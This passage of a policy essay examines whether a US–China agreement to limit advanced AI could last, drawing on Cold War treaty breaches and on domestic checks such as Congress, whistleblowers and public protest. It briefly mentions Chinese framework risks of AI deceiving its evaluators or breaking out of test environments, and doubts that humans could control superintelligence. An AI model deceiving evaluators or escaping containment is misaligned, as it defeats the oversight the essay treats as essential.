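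Trump's other remarks that week were more accommodating. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In the RAND model, this last remark amounts to claiming that *A* is far larger than *B*, the belief that makes racing attractive. Bessent likewise said that the United States had to stay ahead, and that its lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

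Trump's AI policy may not last. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. But one member is far short of a majority, and Trump can veto bills for two more years.

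Beijing has responded coolly to calls for a slowdown but has not rejected them outright. On 14 September Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about Amodei's proposals, and the spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as an answer to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. He thinks the ministry took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

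Amodei's proposal gave China good reason to be suspicious because it paired a slower pace with tighter controls on chips and models. A Chinese official could reasonably see it as a plan to preserve America's lead. The same official might react differently to a limit that applied equally to both countries and came with looser chip controls, but no government has offered one.

Chinese regulators recognise some of the dangers that worry Amodei. Zhao notes that the risks listed in a national standards committee's safety framework include AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or breaks out of a test environment. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let officials inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but they apply to services offered to the public, and an internal project might fall outside them. The binding rules also don't give outside evaluators an ongoing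 place inside a laboratory.

China may even care less about winning this race than Washington assumes. The CNAS report leaves open how far Beijing is pursuing AGI rather than spreading useful but less capable systems through its economy. If Chinese leaders expected little advantage from being first, their *A* − *B* might be 20 instead of 60. Being faster would then be worth only 4 points, and at a cost of 5 they would prefer mutual restraint. They would still accelerate if they were sure that the United States would, so an American president who wanted restraint might find it easier to get than one who assumed that China was already racing.

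### How arms treaties fared without an enforcer

If the two governments did agree on a limit, nobody could force either to keep it. The same was true of the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, yet both countries kept to many of their terms for decades. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, neither built a nationwide missile defence. The United States shut its one permitted site in 1976 because Congress thought it was a waste of money. Limits are easy to keep when they forbid things a government does not much want. The harder cases are those where one side broke a treaty or left it.

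The ABM Treaty required each country to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a defence of the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking spacecraft. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviets of a violation, but stayed in the treaty and imposed no penalty. It eventually said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the radar was gone. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted that treaty, stopped construction in 1987. In 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty, and Soviet crews later dismantled the structure.

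The United States got what it wanted without force, but waited six years for the admission. It could safely wait because one unfinished radar did nothing to protect Soviet cities from thousands of American warheads.

The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention lasted much longer. While it was helping to draft the convention, which came into force in 1975, it was also greatly expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and the United States never lodged a complaint.

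In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and revealed what he knew about it. The American and British governments still raised the matter with Gorbachev only in private, because they did not want a public quarrel while the Cold War was ending. Iklé had warned of this kind of reluctance in 1961. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Visits to verify this broke down within a few years, and American officials still accuse Russia of having an offensive programme.

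The United States itself ended the ABM Treaty by withdrawing. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the United States needed defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two presidents signed a new treaty cutting their countries' deployed warheads in May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier treaty that had never come into force.

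The United States faced very few immediate consequences for leaving, but some came later. When Putin presented a new generation of nuclear weapons in 2018, including the Poseidon torpedo, he said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The Biden administration called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding data and notifications that the treaty required, as Russia had. American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United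 States did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

In these cases, nobody attacked the country that broke or left a treaty, and no sanctions brought it back. The most effective pressure was the American refusal to conclude another agreement that Gorbachev wanted. Otherwise the injured government protested, copied the breach or did nothing. Each could tolerate the breach because it did not threaten their large nuclear arsenal. A violation of an AI limit might be over in months and leave the other country no chance to recover, so its government could not count on having six years for diplomacy.

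The record suggests how to make an AI bargain last longer. Gorbachev's reversal shows the value of tying a limit to something both governments want, such as trade in chips or a treaty on nuclear weapons. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years partly because a nationwide defence takes years to build and is easy to see, so neither side had to fear a sudden breakout. An AI agreement that left a million chips in working data centres would lack that protection.

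### Restraints inside each country

A great power's own citizens and officials might stop it from abandoning a limit, and they could do so without risking nuclear war. Relations between the US and China now depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump, then 80, told Xi, then 73, in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A limit meant to last for decades would need support from people who will still be there after both leaders are gone.

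Congress has held a president to a treaty before. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed far more testing of space-based defences than earlier presidents had thought. Congress responded in 1987 by refusing to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading. It would have less power over AI, because private companies pay for most of the training. It could instead make large training runs a crime, but a president can veto such a bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Frudd reports that Congress has yet to pass even the two narrower bills on human judgement in military AI that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June.

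An AI treaty's limits would be more durable if Congress also wrote them into domestic law. When President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued him for acting without Congress's approval, and a federal judge dismissed the case. A future president could probably leave an AI treaty in the same way. But the domestic law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, and an American company that broke it would risk prosecution.

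The weak point is that the president controls the prosecutors and could tell them not to enforce a limit. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay. Congress could reduce this danger by letting state governments or private citizens sue a company that exceeded an AI limit, though a court case could take longer than the training run.

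China's legislature and courts offer much less protection. The full National People's Congress has never voted down a proposal from the leadership. The closest it came was in 1992, when about a third of the delegates did not support the Three Gorges Dam, and the government built it anyway. Judges answer to the Communist Party and could not order its leaders to keep a treaty.

The party's power over companies could help it enforce AI limits, but also abandon them. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. Chinese leaders could probably halt a company's training run just as quickly, without a new law or a lawsuit. They could also let the company start again the next day, and no Chinese institution outside the leadership could stop them.

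Whistleblowers matter most when a violation is secret, as Pasechnik's defection showed. Article X of the MIRI draft would protect them. If a government openly defies the limit, whistleblowers have no violation to reveal, but they could still tell other governments how close the project is to success and whether its developers keep copies of the model elsewhere. An enforcer would need this information to judge whether a strike would work.

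American insiders can go to journalists, members of Congress or a lawyer, although they would risk prison if the government had classified the project. Chinese insiders have fewer choices. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading false information after he warned colleagues about a new virus. Someone who exposed a state AI project would be in far greater danger and would probably have to leave the country first, as Pasechnik did. A treaty can require governments to protect whistleblowers, but a government that has just defied the treaty is unlikely to protect them.

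Company staff could refuse to work on a prohibited system. In 2018 around 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies. But staff may also want a project to continue. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom owned shares in the company, threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days.

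The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for scientists who hope to stop a weapon by quitting. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience before the Alamogordo test in July 1945. A few dozen people with rare skills would have more effect if they refused to take part, but their refusal would matter less as AI systems took over more of their tasks. Chinese researchers could hardly organise such a protest openly, though they could work slowly or badly.

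Public opinion can influence both governments, usually when a policy affects people's own lives. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of one the following year. President Reagan never accepted a freeze, but in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

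Crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 lockdowns in late November 2022, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within two weeks. The spread of the virus and the damage to the economy had also made the policy hard to continue. But lockdowns had shut millions of people in their homes, whereas a training run in Inner Mongolia would not disrupt anyone's daily life. Censors could also keep most people from learning that the run was dangerous.

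Pressure from abroad could weaken all of these restraints. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, a Chinese scientist who had argued for stopping the project would look like a traitor. An American senator who wanted to obey an AI limit would face similar suspicion if China had just sabotaged a laboratory in California. Economic pressure is less likely to have this effect if the enforcers offer to lift it as soon as the project stops, because the project's opponents at home can then argue that stopping would benefit the country.

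The difference between the two political systems also affects how far each government can trust the other. In the example with a cost of 20, each must think its rival is more than 60 percent likely to hold back. Chinese officials could get some of that assurance from an American law that a president could not repeal alone. A Chinese law would not reassure American officials, because the leaders who made it could drop it at any time. American officials would need inspectors at the data centres, or good evidence that China's leaders themselves fear what their companies might build.
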